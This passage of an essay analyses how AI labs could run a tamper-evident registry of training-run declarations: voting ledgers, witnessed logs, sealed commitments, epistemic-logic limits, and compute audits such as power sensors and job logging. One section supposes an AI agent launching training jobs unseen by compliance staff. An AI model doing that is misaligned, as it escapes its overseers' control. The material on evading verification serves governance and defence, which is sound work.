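The first lets the ledger continue if $f$ members stop voting. The second concerns overlap. Any two sets of $q$ voters have at least $2q-n$ members in common, and if that number is greater than $f$, at least one of them is honest. An honest member votes for only one version of an entry, so two conflicting versions cannot both get $q$ votes. The conditions are compatible only if $n \ge 3f+1$. (Working protocols add further rounds of voting, so that the ledger does not get stuck when the votes split.)

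| Members | Deviators tolerated | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 19 | 6 | 13 |

Such a ledger, run by the six companies that signed the accord, would tolerate one deviator. A seventh member would raise this to two. To keep the record safe even if all six companies conspired to alter it, they would have to add 13 outside voters, such as universities or auditors.

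The count assumes that members deviate independently, but they may not. A government could order every lab in its country to sign a false entry. If three of seven members were Chinese companies and four were American, either government could make at least three members deviate, and the ledger tolerates only two. Adding more labs from the same two countries would not help, because one country would always have at least half the votes. Each country's share has to stay below a third, which leaves more than a third for neutral parties. Three American labs, three Chinese labs and four neutral members would be enough.

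With at most $f$ deviators, an entry is permanent as soon as it has enough votes. If every honest lab also receives it within Δ, the ledger satisfies T-Δ-acceptability, the condition in Halpern and Pass's theorem, with T = 0. (The theorem doesn't require T-consistency, which fails at T = 0 because one lab's copy can temporarily be an entry ahead of another's.) The honest labs therefore get Δ-□-common knowledge of the newest entry without waiting for later entries. In an outage longer than Δ, entries would arrive late, but the labs' copies would not conflict.

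If the labs were sure that messages always arrive on time, they could tolerate more deviators by using a signature protocol that Dolev and Strong published in 1983. Each lab that receives a new entry adds its own signature and passes the entry on. To tolerate $f$ deviators, the labs do this for $f+1$ rounds. By the end, either every honest lab has seen the same version or every honest lab knows that the sender signed more than one, and they can all reject the entry. With six labs and one round a day, they could tolerate four deviators by waiting five days, which is short compared with a large training run. But an outage longer than a day could leave honest labs with conflicting records, whereas the voting ledger would only pause.

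A change of membership can be recorded as an entry, which the existing members vote on and which takes effect from a stated point in the ledger. Everyone then knows whose votes count for each later entry. When Lab D joins, it can check the signatures on old entries, so it doesn't have to trust whoever sends it the record. It does need a reliable copy of the current membership list, because former members could use their old keys to sign a false history. A lab that goes silent without formally leaving is also a problem, because it counts toward the number of deviators that the others can tolerate.

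### A log that outsiders watch

Website security offers a third model. A browser accepts a website's encryption key because an organization called a certificate authority has signed a certificate for it. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, in which certificates go into public, append-only logs. A website's owner can check the logs for certificates it never requested. Lab A could likewise check the registry for false declarations made under its name.

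The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers the whole record. It signs this hash, along with the date and the number of entries, to produce a *tree head*. To prove that an entry is in a log of 1,000, the operator needs to supply only about ten hashes. Another short proof shows that a new tree head covers everything the old one did, so the operator can't delete an entry from a log that Lab A is following without Lab A noticing.

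These proofs do not stop the operator from keeping two logs, one for Lab A and one for Lab B, each with valid proofs. The labs would find out if they compared tree heads. The original standard for Certificate Transparency left the method of comparison to be designed separately. One method uses *witnesses*, independent organizations that each store the latest tree head and sign a new one only if it extends the old one. The labs ignore any tree head with too few witness signatures.

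The arithmetic is the same as for votes. With seven witnesses and five required signatures, two conflicting tree heads would have at least three signers in common. If no more than two witnesses are corrupt, at least one of those three would be honest and would have refused to sign both. A witness has far less work than a voting member, because it stores one tree head and checks one short proof at a time. Witnesses also don't need to be competitors, so national AI safety institutes or universities could fill the role.

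The operator can still refuse an entry or go offline. In Certificate Transparency, an operator that accepts a certificate signs a receipt promising to add it within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. If the certificate is missing after that, the receipt and the next tree head together prove that the operator broke its promise. An operator that refuses to give a receipt leaves no such proof, so a registry would be safer with two or three operators.

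Witness signatures also do not stop an operator from showing Lab B an old tree head while Lab A sees today's. The two heads don't conflict, but Lab B misses the newest entries. This breaks the guarantee that every honest copy catches up within Δ. The labs can restore it by requiring a new tree head every day, even when nothing has changed, and by sharing tree heads and entries with one another. Lab B would then know by the end of the day that something was missing, and could get it from another lab.

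To join, a new lab only has to download the log and check it against a tree head that enough witnesses have signed. A lab can leave without affecting the others because labs have no votes. Replacing a witness takes more care because every lab has to switch to the new witness list at the same log entry.

The major browsers enforce Certificate Transparency by rejecting most certificates that come without proof of logging, so an unlogged certificate is almost useless. A registry of training runs would lack this enforcement, because a model works equally well whether or not its developer declared the run.

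### Ten declarations a quarter

A registry of large training runs would receive entries far less often than Bitcoin, so waiting for later entries would take far longer. If the labs together make ten declarations a quarter, and each declaration gets its own block as it arrives, the average gap between entries is just over nine days. Six later entries would then take about 55 days to accumulate. Lab A's example run lasts 116 days, so it would be nearly half over before the other labs could rely on its declaration.

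That is the average wait, but if declarations arrive at random, the wait is longer than a full quarter about 7% of the time. The delay also grows as the development agreement becomes more successful. If all the labs stopped starting large training runs, no new declarations would arrive, and the last six entries would never settle. Δ-weak growth does not prevent this, because it allows the longest copy to stop growing.

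Blank entries would fix this. If each of six labs had to post one every day, six entries would follow any declaration within about a day. On a mined chain, each block of blank entries would still have to require computational work, since otherwise an attacker could lengthen a rival chain without doing any. Bitcoin's miners already produce blocks on schedule, even when there are few transactions to include. Each lab could also sign a statement in its daily entry that it has no new training run to declare. If an undeclared run came to light later, the lab could not claim that it had merely been late in declaring it.

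Another remedy is to post a hash of the whole registry to a busy public blockchain once a day. After an hour or so, nobody could easily change that day's record without creating a visible mismatch with the posted hash. If Lab C posted hashes of two conflicting records, everyone could see both hashes, though this would not settle which record was right.

A voting ledger or a witnessed log removes the problem, because signatures make an entry final without any later entries.

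| | Open blockchain | Voting ledger | Witnessed log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | Honest miners have enough of the computing power | At most $f$ of $3f+1$ members deviate | At most $f$ of $3f+1$ witnesses are corrupt, and an operator keeps running |
| Joining and leaving | Anyone, at any time | Members vote on each change | Labs come and go freely; changing witnesses needs agreement |
| When labs can see conflicting versions | Briefly for new blocks, or if an attacker cuts a lab off | If more than $f$ members deviate | If more than $f$ witnesses are corrupt |
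| Wait at ten declarations a quarter | About 55 days, without blank blocks | As long as the votes take to arrive | About a day |

Mining offers little benefit to a handful of named companies. The witnessed log is probably the best fit, because outsiders hold the signatures, and companies that need a registry are unlikely to trust one another to run it. A voting ledger makes more sense if the labs can't agree on a log operator.

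### Sealed declarations

A declaration reveals to rivals when a lab will train its next large model and how big the run will be. Labs may want to keep that secret, and competition law may give them another reason to. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and exchanging future plans can be evidence of such an agreement. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But a shared schedule of training runs, with a cap on their size, would be harder to defend under antitrust law than most safety work.

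Labs could reveal less by sealing their declarations. The hash in Lab A's example entry works as a *commitment*, which binds Lab A to the contents of its private file without revealing them. But a plain hash hides a short file badly. Suppose the file contains only the planned compute, to two significant figures, somewhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ operations. There are only 270 possible values, so Lab B could hash all of them and see which one matched. Lab A therefore adds a long random number $r$ to the message $m$ and publishes

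$$c = H(r, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash procedure. To open the commitment, Lab A reveals $r$ and $m$, and anyone can check that they produce $c$.

Once $c$ is in the registry, the honest labs can have common knowledge that Lab A committed itself to something on March 1, but they don't know what. The file could hold a detailed plan, a false one or something unrelated, and $c$ would look equally random in each case. If Lab A opens the file for Lab B alone, B learns the contents but Lab C does not, and C may not even know that B has seen them. If Lab A posts $r$ and $m$ in the registry, the contents become common knowledge in the same way as any other entry. The founders would need a rule about when labs must open their commitments, and the other labs could then see if one broke it by refusing.

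*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a more elaborate version for arms control. It considers a state, such as North Korea, that is unwilling to hand over a full list of its military sites at the start of negotiations over its nuclear program. The state commits to the complete list on the first day but reveals it in stages, as talks progress and inspectors check each part. It cannot rewrite the later parts in response to what the inspectors have found.

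Lab A could commit to a list of its data centers in the same way and reveal one line at a time. If it attached a separate random number to each line and combined the lines in pairs, as a log operator does, it could prove that any one line was on the original list without revealing the rest. If inspectors found a data center that was not on the list, Lab A could not add it afterwards.

Lab A could even keep the number sealed permanently by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Lab A could use it to show every other lab that the compute figure in its sealed file is below the cap. The honest labs could then have common knowledge that Lab A had committed to a figure below the cap, but the actual training run might still be four times over it.

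## Why the registry cannot show that no run is hidden

The registry tells Lab B about Lab A only through messages (entries, votes, signatures and proofs about sealed files). Lab A can train a model without sending Lab B any message, so no registry design can by itself give the labs common knowledge that nobody is training in secret.

Suppose six labs belong to the registry. In the clean history, all six keep the agreement from January to July, and Lab A declares two training runs, both below the cap. In the secret history, Lab A posts the same entries at the same times and gives the same answer to every question, but it also trains a third model, at four times the cap, in a data center it rents through a subsidiary. The other labs act as they do in the clean history.

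| On July 1 | Clean history | Secret history |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's entries | two training runs | the same two |
| All messages to and from Lab B | as sent | the same |
| Lab B's conduct | honest and compliant | honest and compliant |
| Lab A's undeclared training runs | none | one |

Let $\varphi$ be "no member has an undeclared training run", which is true in the clean history and false in the secret one. Lab B's local state is the same in both, so even in the clean history Lab B does not know $\varphi$. The conditional knowledge that Halpern and Pass use for honest members lets Lab B disregard only histories in which Lab B itself is dishonest, and Lab B is honest in both of these. Lab B therefore does not know $\varphi$ even conditionally, and since Lab B is honest, $E_{\mathcal{H}}\varphi$ is false.

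Every variant of common knowledge includes this first level, and the variants differ only in when it must hold. The strict form requires it now, the Δ-□ form from Δ onwards, the time-stamped form when each lab's clock reads T, and the eventual form at some time. Lab B's state is the same in both histories at all of those times, so every variant fails. They keep failing until Lab B sees something it would see in only one of the histories, such as a leaked document or an inspector's report. If only Lab B sees it, the other labs still can't tell the two histories apart.

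Nobody has cheated in the clean history, but Lab A cannot prove through the registry that it has complied. Lab B may think the secret history very unlikely, but unless it can rule that history out, it does not know that Lab A is compliant.

Any evidence that cleared Lab A would have to specify a date, because a lab can be compliant in June and start a secret training run in July. An inspector can vouch only that Lab A has, in van der Meyden's phrase, "not yet failed". Since the Δ-□ form requires a fact that stays true, the suitable claim is "Lab A had no undeclared training run up to June 30". The two histories show that the registry cannot establish this claim either.

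The labs cannot rule out a hidden training run from the absence of an entry. According to *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems*, agents can learn from silence if messages arrive within a known time and no agent is faulty. For example, if Lab A were certain to declare every training run within a day, a day without a declaration would prove that it had started none the day before. Researchers have extended this inference to agents that may crash, but it fails for agents that may do anything, including hide a run by not declaring it. Requiring a signed daily statement that there is nothing to declare would not solve the problem, because Lab A can sign that statement in the secret history too.

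More cross-checking between the labs' computers would not reveal a hidden run. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, in *The Fault Detection Problem*, asked which faults a network can detect if its designers may add extra messages to the original protocol. Each computer in their model has a "terminal", which stands for whatever it does locally and out of the others' sight, such as a training run. They sort all possible faults into four classes and prove that only two are detectable: sending a message that a correct computer would not send, and failing to send one that it would. Lab A's hidden training run falls into an undetectable class, in which all the evidence is consistent with every computer being correct. Any alarm it set off would also go off if Lab A had sent the same messages without a hidden run, and would then accuse a compliant lab.

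Faults that affect messages are much easier to catch. *TNIC* (2025), a design for trusted network hardware, includes a protocol that detects them as long as one machine is correct, but it explicitly excludes faults that nobody can observe through the network. One honest lab might therefore be enough to expose a rival that signs conflicting entries. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's proof assumes that messages are the only evidence, and they warn that their results may not hold where computers can produce evidence of other facts. Audits would have to supply such evidence.

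### Defining the problem away

Writing the duty to declare into the ledger protocol, as noted earlier, would not reveal which labs are honest. It would, however, give the honest members common knowledge that every honest member has declared all its training runs, since that would now be true by definition. But "all honest members are honest" is true whether six labs comply, or one, or none. Lab B wants to know that the honest members include everyone:

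$$\mathcal{H} = \mathcal{A}$$

Under the new definition this is true in the clean history and false in the secret one, so Lab B does not know it.

The conditional definition of knowledge makes the mistake easy to miss. The formula $B_i^{\mathcal{H}}(i \in \mathcal{H})$ looks like "lab $i$ believes that it is honest", but it stands for $K_i(i \in \mathcal{H} \Rightarrow i \in \mathcal{H})$, which is true of every lab. In the secret history, it is true even of Lab A, whose managers know that they rented the data center for a hidden run.

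The new definition also makes the ledger's own guarantees harder to apply. A voting ledger with seven members tolerates two that deviate from its protocol. If three members train in secret but vote correctly, the ledger still works, but under the new definition all three are deviators, so the proof that the ledger works no longer applies. It is better to keep the rules for training separate from the rules for voting.

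A subtler proposal uses *acc*, the condition Halpern and Pass place on each member's knowledge when a blockchain can fail through bad luck. The founders could define *acc* as "the ledger works properly and no member ever has an undeclared training run". Conditional on *acc*, every honest lab would then know $\varphi$, know that the other honest labs know it, and so on through every level.

But Theorem 6.3 also requires *acc* to have probability at least 1−ε against every strategy an attacker might use. Suppose for simplicity that the ledger never fails and that only Lab A might cheat.

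| Lab A's strategy | Probability of *acc* |
|---|---|
| Never train in secret | 1 |
| Toss a coin and train in secret if it lands heads | ½ |
| Always train in secret | 0 |

Because the guarantee must hold in the worst case, ε must be 1, which guarantees only that the probability of *acc* is at least zero.

The founders may think Lab A is unlikely to follow the last strategy, but giving that a probability means putting odds on an attacker's choices, which Halpern and Pass avoid. The design of a mining puzzle determines the odds of a lucky streak, but nothing in a ledger protocol determines how likely a company's managers are to cheat. If the founders put the chance of the last strategy at 2% and assume that Lab A otherwise never cheats, *acc* has a probability of 98%. That figure would be their estimate of Lab A from before the registry existed, and Lab A's rivals might not share it.

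### What the labs still have in common

It is still common knowledge that either Lab A's entries are complete or Lab A has broken the agreement. Any lab that has read the agreement can infer this from the duty to declare. By itself, this is as uninformative as "all honest members are honest", but it becomes useful when combined with the entries, because the honest labs have Δ-□-common knowledge of those entries.

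Suppose the agreement requires labs to declare a training run before starting it, and the settled record up to July 1 contains two declarations from Lab A. The honest labs then have common knowledge that any third above-threshold run Lab A started before July was a breach. In November, a former employee produces documents describing such a run, which began in March. The labs, including any that joined in September, may argue about whether the documents are genuine, but they don't have to argue about what Lab A had declared or when.

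*Accountability and Reconfiguration* (2021) describes two ways to deal with failures in computing. Designers can build a system that keeps working despite them, or they can detect them afterwards and produce undeniable evidence against whoever was at fault. For a hidden training run, the registry supplies only the part of that evidence that shows what Lab A claimed. Proof that the run took place has to come from elsewhere. How much a lab would fear being caught in a false declaration depends on the penalty in the agreement, the law and the chance of detection.

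Occasionally the entries alone are enough to show that a lab has misreported. *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Schlögl and Schmid, 2023) proves that an agent can conclude from a single message that another agent is faulty, if no correct agent could have sent that message. An example is a report that contradicts the sender's own earlier report. If Lab A states in April that it has started no training run since January, and in June that it started one in February, everyone can see that at least one entry is false, even without knowing which.

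A lab's confession also proves that it broke the agreement, provided the agreement forbids false entries. Suppose Lab A posts "We had an undeclared training run last year". Lab A broke the agreement last year if the entry is true, and broke it by posting the entry if it is false. The registry can therefore give the honest labs common knowledge that a member is *not* compliant. It cannot give them common knowledge that a member is compliant, because a lab with a hidden training run would post the same denial as a lab without one.

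### Belief, hope and the need for several reporters

Lab A's denial still carries some information. We can work out how much using a logic that Roman Kuznets, Laurent Prosperi, Ulrich Schmid and Krisztina Fruzsa developed for networks whose members may lie.

In such a network, no agent can know outright that an event took place. Suppose Lab B's server holds a copy of entry 100. In another possible history, nobody posted anything and no message ever arrived, but an intruder took over the server and wrote the whole record into its memory. Philosophers call this scenario the brain in a vat. The server's memory is the same in both histories, so Lab B does not know that anyone posted entry 100, even if every lab is behaving perfectly. Accurate clocks help a lot with delay but do not solve this problem. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* notes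 that agents in synchronous systems face the same limit.

The remedy is again to make knowledge conditional, this time on being correct. These logicians call $K_i(\mathit{correct}_i \Rightarrow \varphi)$ *belief* and write it $B_i\varphi$.

Under belief, Lab B can ignore the history with an intruder in its server, because Lab B is not correct in that history. It must still consider the secret history possible, because there its own equipment works perfectly and Lab A is at fault.

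For messages from others, the logic adds a weaker notion called *hope*:

$$H_i\varphi = (\mathit{correct}_i \Rightarrow B_i\varphi)$$

Kuznets (2024) argues in *Communication Modalities* that a message conveys exactly "hope", meaning that if the sender is correct, it believes what it sent. Suppose Lab A posts "We have no undeclared training run", and count a lab as correct here only if its entries are sincere. A correct lab would believe this entry, but a faulty lab could post anything. Lab B therefore learns only that if Lab A is correct, Lab A believes its own denial.

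Matching reports from several agents can turn hope into belief. If at most $f$ agents are faulty, any $f+1$ agents include a correct one, so a statement that $f+1$ of them make independently must be true. For example, if up to two agents may be faulty, Lab B needs three matching reports.

Reports often pass through several agents, and Schlögl and Schmid prove a version of the rule for that case. Lab B needs more than $f$ chains of reports, no two of which share an agent. If it already believes that certain agents are faulty, it ignores every chain that includes them and needs one fewer chain for each such agent.

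It is easy to miscount. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* gives an example with two investigators, who each send their findings through three aides. Up to two of these eight people may be corrupt. One aide from each team sends a false report, so the recipient gets four reports that agree and two that don't. Four seems plenty when $f+1$ is three. But the four reports come from only two investigators, and as far as this count goes, both of them could be the corrupt ones. The recipient has two separate chains and needs three. (The paper adds that a protocol designed for the purpose might still settle the case.)

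Usually, only the lab doing a private training run can report on it firsthand. If Labs C, D, E and F all pass Lab A's denial on to Lab B, Lab B has five copies, counting the original, but they all come from Lab A. Even with $f=1$, Lab B needs two independent reports. The other labs can add statements, but they have not seen inside Lab A's data centers and can say only that they have not heard of a hidden run. A second independent report has to come from someone who can observe the machines.

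If there were enough such observers, the labs could build an alarm on their reports. Designing one resembles the problem of "firing rebels with relay", which *Fire!* (2021) analyzed in this logic. *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (Rincon Galeana and Schmid, 2023) lists its three requirements. If enough agents observe the trigger, all correct agents eventually act. No correct agent acts unless a correct agent has observed the trigger. If one correct agent acts, all other correct agents eventually do too. Tolerating $f$ faulty agents requires at least $3f+1$ agents in total, so four could run the alarm with one liar among them. For the labs, the trigger would be evidence of an undeclared training run, and the action might be to suspend the cap.

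### Whether a lab knows its own conduct

We have assumed that Lab A knows about all its own training runs. The logic treats a lab as a single agent with a single local state, but a real company has teams, subsidiaries, contractors and AI agents that can start jobs. A research group might combine several jobs that were each below the threshold. A contractor might continue training a model on its own account, or an AI agent might launch a job in a cloud region that the compliance staff never check. The person who signs the daily statement could then sign a false one in good faith.

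Schlögl and Schmid show a similar limit for computers that may be faulty. A computer can sometimes discover that it is faulty, by finding in its records an action that its protocol did not allow, but it can never establish that it is correct. Lab A's compliance office is in much the same position when it checks its job scheduler's log. One undeclared job above the threshold proves a breach, but a clean log proves at most that this scheduler ran no such job.

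This also weakens the earlier claim that the labs have distributed knowledge of whether anyone has broken the agreement. If Lab A's managers do not know about the contractor's job, pooling what all the labs' managers know would not reveal it.

The founders could ask for statements that a signatory can check, such as which accounts and data centers the lab searched and what it found. They would also need a rule on whether a training run by a contractor or an AI agent counts as the lab's own. Without one, a lab could answer any accusation by saying it had not known about the run.

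### How far a company resembles a faulty processor

In this logic, the environment causes every fault by interfering with an agent that is trying to follow its protocol. Kuznets and his coauthors argue that the logic can represent a malicious agent the same way, because such an agent pretends to follow its protocol. Treating the two alike does not distort an analysis of what Lab B can know, because a contractor's mistake and a deliberate deception by Lab A's managers can produce identical messages.

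The model fits less well when we have to choose $f$, the maximum number of faulty agents. Rincon Galeana and Schmid state the usual assumption that the agents know this number but do not know who is faulty. An engineer can estimate it from failure rates and add spare machines, but nobody has failure rates for compliance with a cap on training. The labs are also under the same competitive pressure, so a reason for one to cheat may be a reason for all six. If more than $f$ labs cheat, the guarantees typically lapse altogether.

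Engineers can also safely ignore faults that nobody can detect. *GeoShield* (2025), a system for protecting networks of computers that control physical equipment, ignores compromised machines that still behave correctly, because they do the system no harm. In the secret history, Lab A behaves towards the registry exactly as a compliant lab would. The harm comes from the training run, which is outside the system that the registry protects.

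Finally, "correct" and "faulty" are crude categories for companies, which may be truthful about some things and not others. Kuznets proposes generalizing hope to speakers of several types, and calls the result *creed*. The listener works out what each type would have to know before making a given statement. In his example, an island has knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If an islander says to a companion, "At least one of us is a knave", he must be a knight and the companion a knave. A listener who knows that a speaker always lies can learn as much from him as from a speaker known to always tell the truth.

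Suppose Lab A declares a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and the cap is 6 × 10²⁶. If Lab A reports accurately, the true figure is 4 × 10²⁶. If it understates its figures by up to 20%, the true figure is at most 5 × 10²⁶, still below the cap. If it lies whenever it benefits from lying, the true figure could be anything. The entry does not help Lab B work out which of these cases it is facing.

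## Checking declarations with audits and compute accounting

An inspector can supply some of the evidence that the registry lacks. Suppose an inspector examines Lab A's own data centers and posts a report in the registry on July 8, stating that no undeclared training took place there before July 1. If the inspector is honest and could not have missed such a run, Lab B can rule out secret training in those buildings before July 1. Lab B still cannot rule out a secret run in a rented data center that the inspector never visited.

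Lab B has learned only that no undeclared run took place in the buildings on the inspector's list, which is less than it wanted to know. If the honest labs already have common knowledge that the inspector is reliable, the posted report gives them common knowledge of this fact, in the Δ-□ form. A report that goes only to Lab A's board, as under the September accord, doesn't change Lab B's local state, so Lab B can't use it to rule anything out.

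Real inspectors can miss things. If an inspector could have issued a clean report despite a secret training run, Lab B does not strictly know even the narrower fact. The report is still evidence against a secret run, and the better the inspector, the stronger that evidence is. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, accept that checks never give complete certainty and suggest that a verifier might settle for 90% confidence.

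### Four things to check

Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. They consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, because checking smaller ones would mean intruding on far more people. They divide verification into four subgoals. An auditor who established all four could deduce that nobody had broken the rules at that scale.

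| What an auditor has to establish | What the registry contributes | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs were as described | A dated claim that the lab cannot change later | Reruns of parts of the training, or records from the chips |
| They have the required properties | For a cap on size, a figure that anyone can compare with the cap | For other rules, tests of the model |
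| Known data centers did no large undeclared work | The declared work, to subtract from the total | Measurements of how much work the chips did |
| Nobody has a hidden data center | A list of data centers and chips, if the founders require one | Tracking of chips from the factory, inspections, whistleblowers |

A registry that lists only training runs would help mainly with the first two. Baker and colleagues want companies to declare both the large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. The founders could add chip holdings to the registry, and labs might object less to declaring these than to declaring training runs. A list of data centers is less useful to a competitor than details of a model, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

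A developer that wants to cheat has to get past only one of the four checks, and will presumably choose the weakest. Baker and colleagues conclude that the overall chance of catching a violation is about equal to the chance at the weakest check. Suppose auditors catch a false description 95% of the time and undeclared work in a known data center 90% of the time, but find a hidden data center only 60% of the time. The overall chance is then about 60%, and better checks on the declared training runs would not raise it.

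### Where the chip-hours went

The third check uses subtraction. Suppose Lab A's only data center has 100,000 chips, and the agreement requires labs to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations. The example run that Lab A declared for March 2027 takes up most of the data center's time in the first half of that year.

| January to June 2027 | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available | 434 |
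| Declared training run | 278 |
| Serving customers and smaller jobs | 126 |
| Unexplained | 30 |

At 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 30 million chip-hours are enough for 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about half the threshold. Lab A can therefore argue that it did not have enough compute for an undeclared run that reached the threshold.

For the subtraction to be reliable, an auditor has to confirm that the data center has 100,000 chips, that Lab A has no others, and that the jobs in the log are what Lab A says they are. Counting chips needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers and installing cameras. To find chips in undeclared places, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips.

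Confirming what the jobs were is harder. An auditor could rerun randomly chosen parts of the training and see whether the results roughly match. But Lab A would not want to hand its code and data to an outsider, and the auditor could not rely on a computer that Lab A controls, so the rerun would have to happen in a data center that both trust.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which the verifier chooses what to check after the work is finished. Devices in the data center record evidence of what the chips did. The company keeps the evidence, and the verifier receives only signed hashes. The verifier then picks some of the evidence at random, and the company has to submit it to a secure computer that reveals only an agreed result.

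Lab A could post those hashes in the registry, as it would for a sealed declaration, before anyone knew which parts the verifier would pick. The other labs would still have to trust that the recording devices had captured everything.

### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the ways of gathering evidence into six "layers". In principle, a full version of any one layer could be enough for all four checks, so a second layer would provide a backup.

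| Layer | What it observes | Readiness, as judged in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The code and data that the chips run | Some versions are common, but probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Needs development; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signs of activity | Technical problems unsolved; sensors and trusted computers still to build |
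| Whistleblower programs | What employees know and choose to report | Ready to set up; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | What employees reveal when questioned | Simple, with precedents; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | What spies, intercepted signals and hacking uncover | Already in use; effectiveness unclear |

Backup checks help most when they fail for different reasons. Three checks that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5% if their failures were independent, but only 50% if they all missed the same violations.

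The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. They work because large projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's Gemini paper. If 50 people knew about a secret training run, and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. With ten people, it would be 18%. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection may weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

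The technical layers have made some progress. Before the 2025 assessment, the UK AI Security Institute had run a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined that used security features in chips to run safety tests on AI models while keeping confidential information private. But Baker and colleagues expected that capable attackers could break the existing versions of those features.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) estimates how much hidden computing could go unnoticed if an auditor had only the company's declaration and an analog sensor, in this case a power meter. The estimate is given as a fraction of what the machine could do in the whole period at its declared kind of work. Based on measurements of Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16, so the meter alone rules out very little. The figure fell to 0.059 with the strongest additional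 checks the paper considers, such as letting the auditor rerun the declared work.

If the same fractions applied to Lab A's data center, which can do about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in half a year, a power meter alone could not rule out a hidden run of 9 × 10²⁶ operations, one and a half times the example cap of 6 × 10²⁶. The additional checks would reduce the largest run that could stay hidden to about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is less than half the threshold for declaring a run.

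Recognizing what kind of work a chip is doing may be easier than measuring how much it does. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a current sensor to the power supply of a single chip. He trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches of prohibited training, including training he had tried to disguise, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The method depends on reliable recordings of the permitted work. Kimpson used a small model and did not test the method against an operator who adapts to the detector.

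If each of Lab A's 100,000 chips produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, an auditor would get more than 11,000 an hour, which is far too many. The auditor would instead have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should cause. Nobody has yet shown how well this works at that scale.

Network taps are still at the design stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on every link between a data center and the outside world, which would give the verifier hashes of all the traffic. The device is meant to stop a company from moving the results of secret work out of the data center. According to the paper, it would not directly prevent the secret work, though more taps inside the data center could help prevent it.

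In July 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that checks on data centers could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. The field is growing but still small. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on the subject in May 2026. Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) described "a small group of engineers" working on the technology. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, reported that the tools were still not ready to deploy in December. According to this overview, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm it, and better tools would allow the data centers to reopen.

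### Regular reports on all computing

A registry of training runs leaves out most of what a lab does with its chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide all their computing between purposes such as AI research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the computing they can see matches the report and that no other computing is hidden from them.

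Lifland argues that if an agreement only delays large training runs, researchers can keep using smaller experiments to find better training methods. Those improvements would accumulate and could cause a sudden jump when large runs resume. A lab could therefore keep every promise about training runs, and declare each run accurately in the registry, while preparing for that jump. Lifland gives his confidence in the arguments as "medium".

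*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the reports might work. Each company would log every job, recording the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. The log would also include the code and data for research jobs, and the model used and amount of text processed for jobs that run a finished model. If an AI agent started a job, the entry would identify that agent, which would help a compliance office that might otherwise not know about the job.

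The company would then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. It would publish the totals about every two weeks. In one hypothetical example, 64% of computing goes to research that improves capabilities and 19% to serving customers. A company that wanted to slow down could reduce the share going to capabilities research, and its competitors could see the change in the next report.

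Each report would describe about 30 research projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities. The company would choose them at random, giving projects that used more computing a higher chance of selection. If 10% of the computing in this class really belonged in the other one, the chance that at least one such project would appear among the 30 is

$$1-0.9^{30} \approx 96\%.$$

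If only 2% belonged to the project, the chance of sampling any of it would be 45% for one report, but about 97% over six reports with a new sample each time. Someone would still have to recognize the project from its description, and a job missing from the log could never appear in the sample.

A third-party auditor would verify each report, which would also list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move to a channel with stronger penalties, such as financial disclosures. They expect executives who might be liable for a false report to check their own companies more carefully. An earlier plan, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would give auditors extensive access inside the companies to enforce minimum shares of computing for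 particular uses, such as 70% for serving customers.

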